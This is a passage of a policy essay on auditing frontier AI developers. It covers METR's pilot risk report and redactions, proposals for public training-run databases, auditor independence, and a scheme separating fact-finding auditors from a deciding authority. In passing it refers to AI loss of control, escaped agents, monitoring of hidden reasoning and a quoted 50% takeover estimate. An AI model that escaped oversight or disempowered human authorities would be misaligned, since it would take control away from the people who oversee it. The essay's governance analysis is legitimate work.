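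METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk that people will lose control of frontier AI, an aim similar to that of its existing risk assessment programme. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess regularly whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of this kind. This is broader than assessing whether one company follows its policy, because the combined risk could grow even if every company kept its own rules.

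The Frontier Risk Report of 2026 was the first attempt. The four companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave without an announcement before it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its findings, but says the pilot did not provide robust accountability.

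Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) reports that Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, wants AI companies to publish their progress towards self-improving AI, along with safety incidents and near misses. He would also require them to meet minimum safety standards and have independent assessors confirm that they do. Benton argues that a company could currently lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

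Better information can undermine a company's factual premises, but readers decide what to do with it. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI can complete on its own, which had doubled about every seven months over six years. Investors can act on such a finding long before legislators do, and the LessWrong post *measuring is not enough anymore* complains that a famous venture capital firm has used METR's graph of this trend as a reason to invest more in AI capabilities.

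### Proposals that reach a company's strategy

Some proposals would give outsiders a better chance to examine a developer's strategy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would help because a strategy belongs to a company, and a regulator that examines one model at a time may never consider it. But a regulator of companies could confine itself to checking their paperwork, so much would depend on what the law required it to ask.

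Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, proposes opening review to the public. Under his plan, described in Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, the law would require AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database that anyone could follow in real time. Academics, auditors, nonprofits and rival companies could raise any concern, and no company could remove them as reviewers. Their access would be narrower than their mandate, since a list of training runs shows what a company is building but not why. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's study, that technical details can help others go faster, is also an objection to the database. The plan also guarantees no response to an alarming entry beyond public argument.

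### An audit needs a criterion

One argument for keeping reviews narrow is that it makes audits easier to trust. Two competent auditors testing whether a chatbot's filter blocks a list of topics should reach the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a company should build frontier AI without either having made a mistake. The company cannot know in advance how to pass a review of that question, and nobody can check the auditors' work by repeating it. Readers would also trust the same auditors less on the filter, because they might suspect that an auditor who dislikes the company's strategy had looked harder for faults.

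The best reply is that someone has to write the criteria, and companies now write many of them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have a safety policy. thezvi complains that Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use. A narrow audit can therefore favour the company's premises without the auditor intending it. Some proposals for new laws also lack detailed criteria. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the third-party audits in one proposed federal framework depend on prerequisites that the framework does not state.

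A company could also give reviewers a criterion for its strategy by saying what would make it change course. Amodei has partly done this. He believes AI can be built safely and says that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. If Anthropic published a list of findings that would change its mind, auditors could look for them without judging whether the strategy was wise.

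### Who answers for a strategy

Owners lose money when a strategy fails, directors can lose their seats, and voters can remove legislators, but an auditor who persuades a company to abandon a good product loses nothing. METR's president, Chris Painter, says METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public cannot dismiss it.

Critics can also challenge a strategy without an audit. Nathan Calvin's objections to Anthropic, which thezvi records, included its deals for $500 billion of computing power. Some directors raise such questions too. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a member of OpenAI's safety committee says the world should probably slow AI development now. He was speaking only for himself, but unlike an auditor, he has a vote on the nonprofit's board.

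These are good reasons not to give auditors a veto over strategy, but weaker reasons to stop them from examining it, since reporting on a decision is different from making it. Shareholders and directors also answer mainly for harm to the company. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Even a far lower risk would fall mostly on people who own no shares and have no vote on a board. Legislators represent these people, but they cannot judge a strategy well if they know it only from the company's own statements.

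### Vague mandates and politics

A reviewer who may examine anything has to choose what to look at, and that choice can reflect politics more than risk. People then argue about the reviewers instead of the product, as they did with Google's short-lived council. Competitors would also have a stake in the outcome. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would protect established companies because new ones could not afford to comply. A reviewer with power over strategy could protect them more directly, by finding that the market did not need another frontier developer. A government could use the same power against a company whose leaders had criticised it. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditors, partly to keep power over AI from concentrating in one institution.

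A board with a broad mandate can still consider a narrow question. Axon's ethics board could examine almost anything, but it voted on a single use of one drone, and both sides gave reasons that an outsider could follow. A narrow mandate also does not keep politics out, because deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political choice. If the threshold appears only in a technical policy, fewer people will notice that choice.

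### Keeping the companies' cooperation

Companies now give evaluators access voluntarily and can withdraw it. METR admits that its need for good relations with developers affected the design of its pilot and smaller decisions during it, such as which redactions to contest. A company would presumably show less to evaluators who might conclude that it should not be building AI at all. Losing access to a model's hidden reasoning or a record of escaped agents in order to assess a company's strategy would be a bad exchange, because that access could prevent a disaster, while the company can ignore an outsider's opinion of its strategy.

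I find no quick answer to this while review remains voluntary.

Legislators could make access compulsory, as Amodei's plan would. Until then, auditors can state in their reports what a company refused to show them, and Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when the company had no good reason for refusing. Even reviews that ask narrow questions may not be fully open, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's 11-week study showed.

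### Separating the audit from the decision

A government could meet several of these objections by giving the two jobs to different bodies. Auditors would establish the facts, and a public authority would decide whether the purpose was acceptable. It might work like this:

1. The authority sets the questions, including what would probably happen if the company did not go ahead.
2. Auditors with compulsory access answer them and say how confident they are, without recommending a decision.
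3. The authority hears from the company, its critics and the people affected.
4. It decides, and publishes its reasons.

In the tutoring company's case, auditors might report that when schools pay by the minute, pupils talk for longer but learn no more algebra. An education minister would then decide whether schools may sign such contracts. For a frontier developer, auditors might report how much AI was speeding up the developer's research and whether its safeguards were keeping pace. The authority would then decide whether the developer could train its next model.

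Britain already divides the work on nuclear reactors in roughly this way. Amodei's plan would partly do the same for AI, since evaluators would supply evidence and the government could block a model. But the government would act when a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities, so a company with adequate safeguards would not have to defend its purpose.

The division works only if the authority chooses the questions. If the company chose them, the auditors' facts would support the company's premises, much as the figures on jobs in Toledo supported the airport. The authority would also need the unredacted report, or it would be in the same position as Toby Ord when he tried to check METR's estimate.

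In the United States, the main obstacle is political. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

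Some legislators want to decide the question of purpose themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US ban on superintelligent AI, and the British MP Alex Sobel has proposed a similar ban for the UK. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". Parliament would decide whether anyone may build such a system, but it would still need technical reviewers with inside access to judge whether an unreleased model met the definition.
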